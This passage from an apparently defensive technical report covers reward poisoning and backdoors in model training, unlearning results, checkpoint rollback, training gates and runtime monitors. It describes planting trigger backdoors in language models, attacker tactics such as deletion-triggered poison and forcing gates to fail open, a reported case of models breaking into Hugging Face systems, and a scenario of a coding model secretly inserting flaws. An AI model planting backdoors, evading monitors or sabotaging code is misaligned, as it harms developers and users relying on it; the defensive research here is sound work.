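AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds, with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The second detector has the higher AUROC but is no better than guessing at the thresholds in the table. These results support the advice in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* to consider only false-alarm rates that people could handle. If 1,000 of 100,000 pairs were poisoned, the first detector at a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 30 of them and wrongly flag 990 clean pairs.

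Testing how well the finished agent performs may not reveal the attack either. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, used false rewards to plant backdoors in agents that controlled simulated walking robots. On two of the robots, performance fell by only 2.18% and 4.59% without the backdoor's trigger, but by up to 82.31% and 71.27% with it.

Comparing several sources of rewards could provide a baseline if the attacker can't reach all of them. In *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Bouhaddi and Adi propose training an agent in several environments and measuring how much the rewards vary between them. If the variance exceeds a set multiple of its expected value, the monitor reports poisoning. They give no detection rates. The method misses an attack that adds the same amount to the rewards in every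 environment, because the variance doesn't change. An attacker who controls one grader that scores all the environments could alter the rewards this way.

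## Why damage remains after an alarm

Even if the monitor catches the false rewards and the developer closes the attacker's route within minutes, the model may still behave badly for as long as anyone uses it. It has already learned from those rewards, and closing the route doesn't change its weights.

A learner with only two options can have this problem. It keeps an average of the rewards from each option and always picks the option with the higher average. Option A truly pays 1, and the learner has tried it ten times. The learner also knows that option B pays 0.5. An attacker then replaces the next four rewards from A with −1. The average for A falls to 0.82, 0.67, 0.54 and finally

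$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 4 \times (-1)}{14} = 0.43$$

This is below 0.5, so the learner switches to B. Because B's rewards match what the learner expects, it never returns to A, where untampered rewards would correct the average. From then on, it gets half the reward it could.

If an alarm goes off straight after the fourth false reward and an engineer repairs the channel, the average for A is still 0.43. Every later reward is genuine, but they all come from B because the learner no longer tries A. Three genuine rewards from A would raise its average to 0.53, enough for the learner to choose it again. Deleting the four false records and recomputing restores A's average to 1.

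The Q-learner in the row of squares recovered without any deletion because the attacker had raised a reward instead of lowering it. A falsely high reward leads a simple learner to try the action, and the true rewards it then receives soon correct its estimate. If the false reward is low, the learner avoids the action and so doesn't receive the rewards that would correct the error. An attacker who can alter only a few records will therefore usually do more lasting damage by making a good action look bad.

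### Counting the tampered updates

A developer can estimate how much of the training an attack reached before anyone stopped it:

$$\text{tampered updates} = \text{update rate} \times (\text{detection delay} + \text{response delay})$$

The detection delay runs from the first tampered update to the alarm, and the response delay runs from the alarm until the optimizer stops using tampered inputs. Suppose the optimizer updates the weights every 10 seconds, the monitor takes 20 minutes to raise an alarm, and an engineer takes another 10 minutes to investigate and stop the run. The attack then affects 180 updates over 30 minutes. Halving the detection delay would reduce that number by 60, as would stopping the run automatically when the alarm goes off.

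The formula counts updates and doesn't measure harm. It overstates the exposure if some batches contained no false records. It also leaves out later honest updates, although they started from weights the attack had already changed.

A few poisoned updates can be enough to change a model's behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia, a language model with 6.9 billion weights, on batches made up entirely of poisoned text. After four batches, a trigger phrase reliably made the model switch from English to German. Four batches take 40 seconds at one update every 10 seconds. An attacker who controls whole batches has unusually good access, but a monitor that takes 20 minutes to raise an alarm would be far too slow to stop one.

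### Why nobody can simply subtract an update

When a neural network is trained, the optimizer calculates each update from the current weights, so a false record also affects every later update, including those computed from genuine records. Its effect can't be removed by recomputing a table of averages, because the network doesn't have one.

In a simple example, a weight's correct value is 1, and each honest update closes half of the gap between the weight and 1. A false update pushes the weight from 1 down to 0, and three honest updates then bring it to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. If the developer now adds back the 1 that the false update took away, the weight becomes 1.875, which is much further from the correct value than before. The right correction is 0.125, which is easy to find here because every honest update halves the gap. In a network with billions of weights, the correction for each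 weight depends on the other weights and on every batch since the attack. The only general way to get the exact correction is to train again without the false records.

Further honest training can repair the damage, but only if the honest data affects the damaged weight. In this example it does. The weight was already recovering, and after ten honest updates it would be within 0.001 of the correct value. But if the weight matters only when a rare trigger appears, and the trigger never appears in the honest data, honest updates will do little to correct it.

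### When honest training washes the damage out

If the two-option learner picked an option at random in 10% of its steps, it would try A in 5% of them. It would then collect the three honest rewards it needs after about 60 steps on average, and the damage would disappear. A learner that keeps trying every option can recover from a short attack, but it will sometimes choose options with lower estimated rewards.

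Language models are harder to repair this way. The earlier finding that 250 poisoned documents can backdoor models of very different sizes comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, but the extra clean text did not make the attack less effective.

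In those runs, the poison was spread throughout the training. Souly and colleagues also trained the language-switching backdoor into Pythia until it worked nearly every time, then stopped the poisoning and continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the batches. When they poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's training, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, a pattern in which each further drop of the same size takes far more steps than the one before.

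The clean training also made the backdoor harder for a tester to find by accident. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected this but left much of the real backdoor in place.

Clean data was more effective against poisoning in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues poisoned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model, at the start of fine-tuning so that it would answer harmful requests when it saw a trigger. After the model trained on 100,000 clean examples, the attack almost never worked, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

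Training directly against the bad behaviour was faster still. Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. Two thousand of these examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero in Pythia, and 100 brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a developer can write such examples only after working out what the attacker taught the model to do.

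The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. According to Souly and colleagues, it used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in an Anthropic Claude model, and they survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. In another 2024 experiment, backdoors for producing gibberish survived later training, but backdoors for answering harmful requests mostly did not.

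More recent results also show that training on clean data alone can fail to remove a backdoor. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models, then trained the models on ordinary text for 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. The backdoors worked as well afterwards as before. Twenty steps is a short test, so this doesn't rule out a slow decline over a longer run. But a developer can't assume that brief clean training after an alarm has repaired any of the damage.

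### Trying to remove the poison

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training data, without retraining it from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

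One of the attacks altered a small share of 50,000 training images to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on new images after ten passes through the data, which is 10% of the original 100 passes.

| Repair | 1.5% of images poisoned | 2.5% of images poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| New model trained on the clean images | 89.2% | 89.2% |
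| Further training on the clean images | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains the model to disagree with its old answers on the poisoned images | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Resetting the last layers and training them again | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which increases the model's error on the poisoned images | 10% | 10% |

With ten possible answers, 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. Further training on clean images was the best unlearning method, but a new model trained for the same number of passes was more accurate, so unlearning had no advantage over retraining in this test.

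Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of narrower attacks. Further training on clean images restored most of the accuracy but usually did not remove a different attack, which made the classifier mislabel particular images. Gradient ascent partly removed that attack, but accuracy fell by well over 10%. Another attack used 355 film reviews containing the word "Disney", with their labels reversed. None of the methods removed its effect from GPT-2, a small language model.

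Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing them takes more steps than an unlearning method's compute budget allows. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods on image classifiers, found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type of attack.

#### Using the trigger

Removal works much better when the developer knows the trigger and can teach the model the right response to it. Bouger and colleagues removed a backdoor by training the model on ordinary text in which they had added the trigger to 1% of the samples but left the normal continuation after it. The model learned to ignore the trigger within twenty training steps, which used only about 200 triggered samples in total.

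This may help explain why GPT-2 kept its "Disney" backdoor. The full version of the attack reversed the label on every training review that contained the word, so the clean data had no examples of the right response.

Developers rarely know the trigger, but they may be able to recover it. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger. Unlearning with the recovered triggers reduced the success rate of five backdoors, including one of the sleeper-agent type, to about 5% or less. With less accurate triggers, the attacks still worked 39 to 100% of the time.

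Bouger and colleagues also found that removing one backdoor can remove others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing a backdoor that changed the text to capitals or lower case. This happened when the removals changed the network's internal responses in similar ways. Backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other types.

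They therefore propose that developers plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's unknown backdoor. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that a similar approach cut the attack success rate to about 1% for several types of trigger.

This is the most promising result so far for a developer who doesn't know the trigger, but every trigger that Bouger and colleagues planted was a string of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern. The researchers also warn that an attacker could design a backdoor to survive the treatment. They could measure success only because they knew every trigger, and a developer facing an unknown backdoor would have no direct way to check that the treatment had worked.

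#### When the list of false records is incomplete

Investigators may find only some of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports an attack that manipulated 1% of the training data. Retraining after deleting 80% of the manipulated data did not remove the harmful effects, because the model learned them again from the remaining 20%. This is unsurprising if an attack needs only a certain number of examples. If 250 documents are enough and an attacker plants 2,000, 400 are still left after the developer deletes 80%.

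One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a simple image backdoor when the researchers knew only 10% of the manipulated data. It reduces the weights that matter most to the known examples, which can also weaken the model on ordinary tasks. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Such a method can therefore succeed where retraining fails when investigators have identified only some of the manipulated data.

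Deleting records can trigger an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who plants poisoned examples along with others that cancel their effect, so the trained model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the cancelling examples, for instance through a data-removal request. When the developer removes them and updates the model, the remaining poison takes effect. After an alarm, the developer should therefore check who chose the records for deletion and retest the model once they are removed.

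### A loss that no algorithm can avoid

Perhaps a better learner could ignore the false records without knowing which they are. For some simple problems, mathematicians have worked out how far this can go. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that receives a fixed set of records, of which an attacker has altered a share $\varepsilon$. They proved that in the worst case every algorithm loses at least

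$$c \, d \, H \, \varepsilon$$

compared with the best policy. Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $c$ is a constant. In a problem small enough for a table, $d$ is the number of pairs of a state and an action. In larger problems, it is the number of features that describe them. More precisely, no algorithm can do better than this with a probability above one in four on every problem of the type they studied.

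A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose there are 10 pairs, all rewards are 0 or 1, and the attacker can alter 1% of the records. At least one pair has a tenth of the records or fewer. If the attacker alters only that pair's records, they can falsify at least a tenth of them, and changing that tenth from 0 to 1 raises the pair's average reward by 0.1.

Suppose an attacker inflates one action's recorded rewards, so that it appears to be better than another action by 0.05 per step when it is actually worse by 0.05. The learner would see the same data if the records were genuine and the first action really were better, so it can't tell which case it is in. Whichever action it picks, it loses 0.05 in reward per step in one of the two cases, or 5 over 100 steps.

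The result holds even if the attacker alters only rewards. It also holds if the learner can decide in advance how often to sample each pair, because some pair will always have the smallest share. With 100 pairs, that share is at most 1%, so an attacker who can alter 1% of the records could replace all of that pair's records.

Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker alters the same share of it. But if the tampering has stopped, each new honest record reduces the altered share $\varepsilon$, and the unavoidable loss shrinks with it. So for these simple problems, the objection that honest training removes the damage is partly right, provided the new records cover the pair that the attacker chose.

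A learner that collects its own data faces a similar limit. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, Di and Gu (2026) studied learners that repeatedly choose an action while an attacker changes the rewards by a total of up to $C$. In the worst case, no algorithm can keep its total loss from the attack below the order of $dC$. Their algorithm comes close to this limit, apart from the loss that learning normally involves even without an attack. Again, the attacker does the most damage by altering rewards for actions that the learner rarely tries.

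The loss of order $dC$ doesn't grow as training continues, whereas the two-option learner loses another 0.5 at every step. A learner designed with tampering in mind can therefore recover far better than a naive one. But developers have to give the algorithm $C$ in advance, and they usually won't know how much an attacker will change.

Both results apply to problems with a simple linear structure, so neither predicts the loss in a large neural network. They also assume that the learner can't tell which records are false. If a log of hashes identifies the four false rewards in the two-option example, the developer can delete them and remove the loss.

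### Copies, derived models and synthetic data

Even a complete repair fixes only the model the developer applies it to. By the time an alarm goes off, other people may have downloaded the weights, fine-tuned them for another task, merged them with another model or compressed them to run on a laptop. Help Net Security quotes a warning that the original developer "cannot control every copy or subsequent modification". The developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone running the old one has to notice the correction and switch to it.

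Hashes identify only exact copies of the tampered checkpoint. Comparing weights, as Cisco's toolkit does, could identify some of the models derived from it. Further training on clean data may have removed a backdoor from some of these models but not others, so each owner would have to test their own.

Someone could also plant a new backdoor in a copy of a model after the developer has repaired the original. Help Net Security describes research by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe in which changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters planted a lasting backdoor.

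Damage can spread inside a developer's own systems without anyone copying the weights. For example, replacing a poisoned reward model stops new false scores but does not change the models already trained against it.

Damage can also spread through synthetic data, which one model writes for training another. If false rewards have given a model a habit that shows in its ordinary answers, a model trained on those answers will probably learn it too. A backdoor is less likely to spread this way, because the model writes normal text when the trigger is absent, but it could still spread if the prompts contained the trigger. Deleting the tampered model does not delete the text it wrote, and without a record of which model wrote each sample, the developer can't separate that text from the rest.

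A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning when a system stores and reuses an agent's experience. After the developer deletes the four false rewards in the two-option example, all the records collected since the attack are accurate, but they come only from option B. A larger learner trained on them would learn very little about option A.

A tampered model's output can also do harm outside AI training. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that secretly adds security flaws to American software. In their scenario, set in late 2028, the developer discovers the backdoor nine months after releasing the model. By then the model has written nearly all the new code at many companies and government agencies, and nobody can tell which parts are safe. Repairing the model would not remove the flaws from that code, so the companies and agencies have to rewrite it.

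## Checking before an update, and undoing one afterwards

A detector can keep a false reward out of a model only if it examines the reward before the optimizer uses it. Take the detector from the earlier example, which flags 99% of altered records and 0.1% of honest ones, in a run with 10 million records of which 100 are altered. Its position changes the outcome even though its accuracy stays the same:

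| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Altered records that change the weights | 1 | 100 |
| Honest records withheld from training | About 10,000 | 0 |
| Alarms for people to check | None, if flagged records are simply dropped | About 10,100 |

A gate is a check that an input must pass before it can change the model. False alarms cause much less trouble at a gate, because dropping 0.1% of the data is usually easier to tolerate than investigating 10,000 alarms.

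The gate should drop individual flagged records rather than whole batches. If one flagged record were enough to reject a batch of 1,000, the gate would reject 63% of honest batches. Dropping individual records can still hurt training if the honest records the gate flags are the most useful ones. For example, when an agent first solves a hard task, its reward may look abnormal.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

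Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it just before it breaks a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a program always breaks at a definite step, after which nothing it does can put things right. Write $\sigma$ for a full run of the program and $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps. A set $G$ of permitted runs is a safety property if

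$$\sigma \notin G \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau: \;\, \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin G$$

In words, every forbidden run has an opening stretch that no continuation $\tau$ can turn into a permitted run. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce this rule by recording whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halting it before it sends a message.

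Applied to training, his result separates rules that look alike:

| Rule | Can a halting monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No update uses a record without a valid tag | Yes | The violation happens at one particular update |
| The optimizer eventually uses every genuine reward | No | It could always still use the reward later |
| The optimizer uses every genuine reward within 1,000 updates | Yes | The monitor can halt the run before the limit passes |
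| The optimizer uses every genuine reward within an hour | No | Halting the run doesn't stop the clock |
| False rewards have no effect on the weights | No | Checking this means comparing the run with another one that had no false rewards |

Developers can enforce the requirement in the last row indirectly, through a stricter rule that implies it, such as never training on a false reward. But then the gate has to detect false rewards, and a valid tag doesn't show that a reward is true.

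The proof also applies only if the monitor can stop the program and see every relevant step, and the program cannot change the monitor. A gate is useless if the optimizer can load rewards from a folder the gate doesn't cover, or if the learning agent can edit the gate's settings.

### Holding a batch instead of stopping the run

Halting a training run over one bad record is a drastic response. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, analysed monitors that can do more. (An automaton is an abstract machine that moves between states as it reads a series of actions.) They compared four kinds, shown here with a training example for each:

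- A truncation automaton can only halt the program, as in Schneider's work. It stops the run at the first bad batch.
- A suppression automaton can also skip an action, so it can drop the batch and let training continue.
- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions. It could order a second grading before the update.
- An edit automaton can do all of these things. It can set the batch aside, order a second grading and put the batch back later.

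Ligatti and colleagues judge a monitor by its soundness and transparency. Soundness means that everything the monitor lets through obeys the rule. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any program that already obeys the rule. A gate that rejected every batch would be sound but not transparent, and the model would learn nothing.

A training system can hold a batch because the update can wait, but many other actions can't be delayed, as *What Can Be Enforced?* (Shawn Ray, 2026) shows for AI agents that send emails and move money. Suppose the rule is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that has to allow or block each payment immediately can't, because it can't take back a payment, and blocking one might stop a customer who was about to confirm.

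In reinforcement learning, however, the policy changes while a batch is held for checking, so the batch describes the behaviour of an older version of the agent. A short delay usually does little harm, but a long one makes the data less useful.

### How a gate checks a batch

For the reward from run 7, episode 412, step 3, a gate in front of the optimizer could work like this:

1. Copy the batch to storage that only the gate can write to, so that nobody can swap a record after the check.
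2. Verify each record's tag, and confirm that its episode and step are still waiting for a reward.
3. Check the source: whether the sender may write rewards for run 7, and whether the hash of its grading code matches the approved version.
4. Check the values, both for this batch and as part of a running total such as CuSum.
5. If everything passes, sign the hash of the batch. The optimizer refuses any batch without this signature.
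6. If a record fails, move it to quarantine and log the reason.

The gate also needs a rule for checks it can't complete, such as when the server that holds the approved hashes is down. A gate that fails open lets the batch through, so an attacker can get past it by crashing that server. A gate that fails closed holds the batch, which protects the weights but lets the attacker stall training.

Normal-looking false rewards and harmless-looking poisoned documents still get through. The early batches of a slow attack also get through, because evidence of the attack takes time to build up. In the earlier CuSum example, an attacker who added 0.1 standard deviations to every reward set off the alarm after about 1,500 records on average. With batches of 500, the gate would have to hold about three batches to keep most of those records out. At 0.01 standard deviations, the delay was about 60,500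 records, or 121 batches. If each update took 10 seconds, holding that many would mean training on data about 20 minutes old.

An attacker can also exploit the gate by damaging genuine rewards in transit so that it rejects them. If the attacker damages only the rewards for one good action, the learner gets no evidence in that action's favour. The gate should therefore count rejections by action and source and ask the grader to resend the rejected rewards.

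Adding more statistical tests to a gate helps only up to a point. *What Can Be Enforced?* uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that, for any chosen rate of misses, there is a rate of false blocks that no combination of tests on the same information can go below. Getting below that limit requires new information, such as a second score from a grader that the attacker can't reach. The error rates can also change once the gate is in use, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next.

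### Verifying only some of the rewards

Grading everything twice could double the work of grading. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) worked out how many rewards a simple learner has to verify. The learner chooses among $K$ actions for $T$ rounds, and each action gives random rewards between 0 and 1. An attacker sees each choice and reward and can replace the reward with any other value in that range. The learner can check the true reward through a secure channel or an audit, but each check takes extra resources.

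Without an attack, a good learner's total loss over $T$ rounds, compared with always taking the best action, grows only in proportion to $\log T$. But this efficiency makes it easy to attack. The attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner picks anything except a target action. The learner soon picks the other actions only rarely, so about $\log T$ false rewards are enough to make it lose a fixed amount per round from then on.

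The defence, Secure-UCB, works as follows:

1. Try every action once and verify the rewards.
2. For each action $i$, keep the average $\hat\mu(i)$ of its verified rewards and their number $N(i)$. Choose the action with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu(i) + \sqrt{\frac{400 \log T}{N(i)}}$$

3. Estimate the gap $\hat\Delta$ between the best action and the runner-up. This is a cautious estimate, and it is 0 while the evidence doesn't clearly separate them.
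4. Verify the reward for the chosen action if

$$N(i) \le \frac{1200 \log T}{\hat\Delta^2}$$

and update its average. Otherwise, take the action but ignore the reward.

The square root in step 2 gives a bonus to actions with few verified rewards, so the learner keeps trying them until it has enough evidence. The averages include only verified rewards, so the attacker can't influence the choice no matter how many unverified rewards they falsify.

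Rangi and colleagues proved that the expected number of verifications and the expected loss both grow only in proportion to $\log T$. They also proved that no algorithm can bring the loss back to this order if its number of verifications grows more slowly than $\log T$.

The formula's constants are large enough to matter, though. In the earlier example, option A gives a reward of 1 and option B gives 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. The formula then requires at least 66,000 verified rewards from A over a million rounds, and at least 99,000 over a billion, which is about 0.01% of the rounds. If the gap were 0.05, it would require 6.6 million over a million rounds, which is more than the number of rounds, so the learner would verify every reward. The constants come from a proof, and smaller ones may work in practice.

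A fixed budget gives a weaker guarantee. If the learner can verify at most $B$ rewards and the attacker can falsify all the others, the worst-case loss is at least of the order of

$$T\sqrt{K/B}$$

This doesn't contradict the result for Secure-UCB, which applies when the gap is fixed and the learner can verify as often as it needs to. For any fixed budget $B$, there are problems in which the actions are too similar for the learner to distinguish them from $B$ rewards.

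If the attacker's total changes are also capped at $C$, unverified rewards can still be somewhat useful. Another algorithm, Secure-BARBAR, uses up its budget early and then limits how far unverified rewards can move an estimate from the verified average. Its extra loss grows roughly with the smaller of $C$ and $T/\sqrt{B}$. This guarantee assumes the attacker must choose the false rewards before seeing which action the learner takes.

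It is unclear how much of this carries over to large models. Rangi and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with changing states to future work. Their learner only has to estimate $K$ averages, so it can ignore most rewards once it knows which action is best. A language model keeps learning from new rewards throughout training, so ignoring the unverified ones would discard most of what it could learn. Having another grader spot-check some rewards could still limit an attack, especially if the attacker can't predict which rewards the developer will check.

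### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

If tampering passes the checks made before an update, the next best thing is to stop the run quickly. On August 18, 2026, after its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI announced a procedure for pausing in response to alarms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

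According to the announcement, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces the activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false positive, and if they can't, they are "expected to pause the activity".

One figure concerns alerting people, and the other is how long those people may investigate before pausing the run. Neither figure is a promise that software will halt the run. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the teams are "required" to pause, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the process is "immediately halted". Both descriptions are stronger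 than OpenAI's own. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives both figures correctly.

Even if the teams meet both targets, up to an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. At one update every 10 seconds, that is 360 updates. The best feature of the procedure is that the run pauses when nobody is sure what happened.

Schneider's distinction between seconds and steps suggests a way to make the rule automatic. No monitor can guarantee that a person will respond to a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, but a program could refuse to make more than 180 updates after the alert unless someone signs an all-clear. The run would then stop even if nobody responded.

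OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The system monitors what models do, so it might catch an agent that breaks into its grader, but OpenAI didn't design it to find reward records that an outsider has altered. The announcement also doesn't describe a procedure for restoring an earlier checkpoint after a pause.

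### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, point out that once a program has accessed a forbidden file, there is no way to "un-access" it. Updates to a model's weights are easier to undo if the developer still has a checkpoint from before the tampering.

Suppose the system saves a checkpoint every 5,000 steps and keeps only the latest two. If tampering starts at step 40,000 and the developer notices it at step 55,000, the saved checkpoints, from steps 50,000 and 55,000, both contain the damage. The developer then has to restart training from the beginning or try to repair the tampered model, and such repairs often fail.

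If the system had kept every checkpoint, the developer could return to step 35,000. The one from step 40,000 isn't safe, because the optimizer may have used the first false reward just before saving it. Repeating the 20,000 steps from 35,000 to 55,000 would take about 56 hours at 10 seconds each. In general, the system has to keep checkpoints going back at least as far as

$$\text{longest detection delay} + \text{time between checkpoints}$$

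Storage is the main obstacle, since a checkpoint of a large model can take up a terabyte or more once it includes the optimizer's state. A developer can use less storage by spacing checkpoints further apart as they get older. Eight copies whose ages double from about 5,000 steps reach back 640,000 steps, which would take 128 copies if they were evenly spaced 5,000 steps apart. However, the developer may have to repeat more steps. If tampering began 21,000 steps ago, the newest clean copy would be about 40,000 steps old. The copies also need protection from the attacker, who could otherwise delete the clean ones.

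#### Finding when the tampering began

A tamper-evident log is the best guide to when the tampering began. Without one, the developer can test saved checkpoints for the bad behaviour, using a binary search to find the first one that shows it. With 12 checkpoints from step 0 to step 55,000, this takes at most four tests.

But a checkpoint that passes may still have been affected by an attack. An attack may need thousands of updates before its effect is large enough for a test to detect, so the developer should go back further than the last checkpoint that passed.

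#### Restoring and retraining

Before restarting, the developer has to close the route the attacker used, or the new run will take in the same false rewards. They should then restore everything the tampering could have changed, including the grader, the code, the settings and any stored experience the agent learns from. The weights and the optimizer's state should come from the same checkpoint, because many optimizers keep running averages of past corrections, which could otherwise carry traces of the false rewards into the restored model.

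In supervised learning, the developer can delete or correct the bad examples and reuse the rest. In reinforcement learning, even the accurate rewards from steps 40,000 to 55,000 were for actions that a tampered policy chose, so it is safer to discard that experience and let the restored agent collect more.

The developer then retrains the model. The new weights won't match those of the old run, so the developer has to test the model's behaviour, checking whether the known problem has gone and whether the model performs as well as expected. If the developer doesn't know a backdoor's trigger, confidence in the repair depends mostly on having correctly worked out when the tampering happened.

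### Sharded training

A developer can prepare for a repair by dividing the training data. In SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated, the developer splits the data into separate parts called shards and trains one model on each. The developer then combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. The developer also divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training one at a time, saving a checkpoint before each.

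If a bad record turns up in the seventh slice of shard 3, the developer restores that shard's checkpoint from before that slice, deletes the record and retrains the shard from there. With ten shards of equal size, at least 90% of the training is unaffected.

The saving shrinks quickly when the bad records are scattered. If $m$ bad records fall at random into $S$ shards, the expected share of shards that the developer has to retrain is

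$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^m$$

If records are assigned at random to ten shards, one tampered record affects 10% of the shards, ten affect 65% on average, and fifty affect over 99%. Grouping the data by source limits the spread, because an attacker who controls one website can then affect only one shard.

Splitting the data can also weaken the attack. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly over ten shards, each model trains on only 25, and in the experiments by Souly and colleagues even 100 were too few to create a backdoor. If all 250 are in one shard, that model may have the backdoor, but the other nine can outvote it.

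The drawback is that each model learns from only a tenth of the data, so the group may perform worse than one model trained on everything, and running ten models takes more compute than running one. This makes SISA poorly suited to large language models, which need huge amounts of data and already take a lot of compute to run. In reinforcement learning, each model would also need its own agent to collect experience. If one grader scored all ten agents, an attacker who took over that grader could still tamper with every shard.

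## Costs and conflicts in safety-critical training

Training on stored data can wait for security checks to finish, but a controller in an electrical substation or a hospital has to act while they run. The controller may also have to learn from data whose owners can't share it, keep working when a check fails, and satisfy a regulator who approved an earlier version.

### Deadlines in an electrical substation

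Devices in many modern substations communicate using the international standard IEC 61850. Sensors send sampled values, a steady stream of current and voltage readings. Protective relays detect faults and send GOOSE messages, which are short announcements such as a command to open a circuit breaker. The most urgent GOOSE messages have to arrive within 3 milliseconds. A sensor that sends 4,000 messages a second sends one every 0.25 milliseconds.

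Neither type of message has built-in security. In 2007 a companion standard, IEC 62351-6, recommended adding RSA digital signatures, but these require arithmetic on very large numbers, which is slow on small processors. Elbez, Keller and Hagenmeyer, in *Authentication of GOOSE Messages under Timing Constraints in IEC 61850 Substations*, compared signatures with authentication tags, using their own measurements for the laptop and an earlier study's for the other devices:

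| Device | RSA signature, 1,024-bit key | Authentication tag |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 4.3 ms | 0.016 ms |
| Server | 0.3 ms | 0.004 ms |
| BeagleBone Black (small single-board computer) | 5–7 ms | 0.023 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 2 (small single-board computer) | 10–12 ms | 0.053 ms |

Only the server signed quickly enough, and substations don't use hardware like that. Signing takes even longer with the 2,048-bit keys now recommended. Farooq, Hussain and Ustun (2019), in *Performance Evaluation and analysis of IEC 62351-6 Probabilistic Signature Scheme*, also found that no RSA scheme was fast enough for time-critical protection. The 2020 revision of the standard therefore switched to tags made with a shared key.

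The switch made forgery easier for an insider. A sensor sends each reading to many devices, and each needs the sensor's key to check the tag. An attacker who takes over any of them can use the key to forge the sensor's readings. *Analysis of Message Authentication Solutions for IEC 61850 in Substation Automation Systems* also lists easy key distribution and public verifiability among the losses.

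Authentication tags are now so fast to compute that they are rarely the bottleneck. Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication*, measured 9.8 microseconds for the standard HMAC tag on a Raspberry Pi and 0.5 microseconds for a lighter tag, Chaskey-12. Preparing and sending a whole message with Chaskey-12 took 72 microseconds, which was fast enough for seven of the eight standard message formats. HMAC would also have been fast enough for those seven. The eighth format sends 96,000 messages a second, which leaves 10.4 microseconds for each, so it would have been out of reach even if computing the tag took no time.

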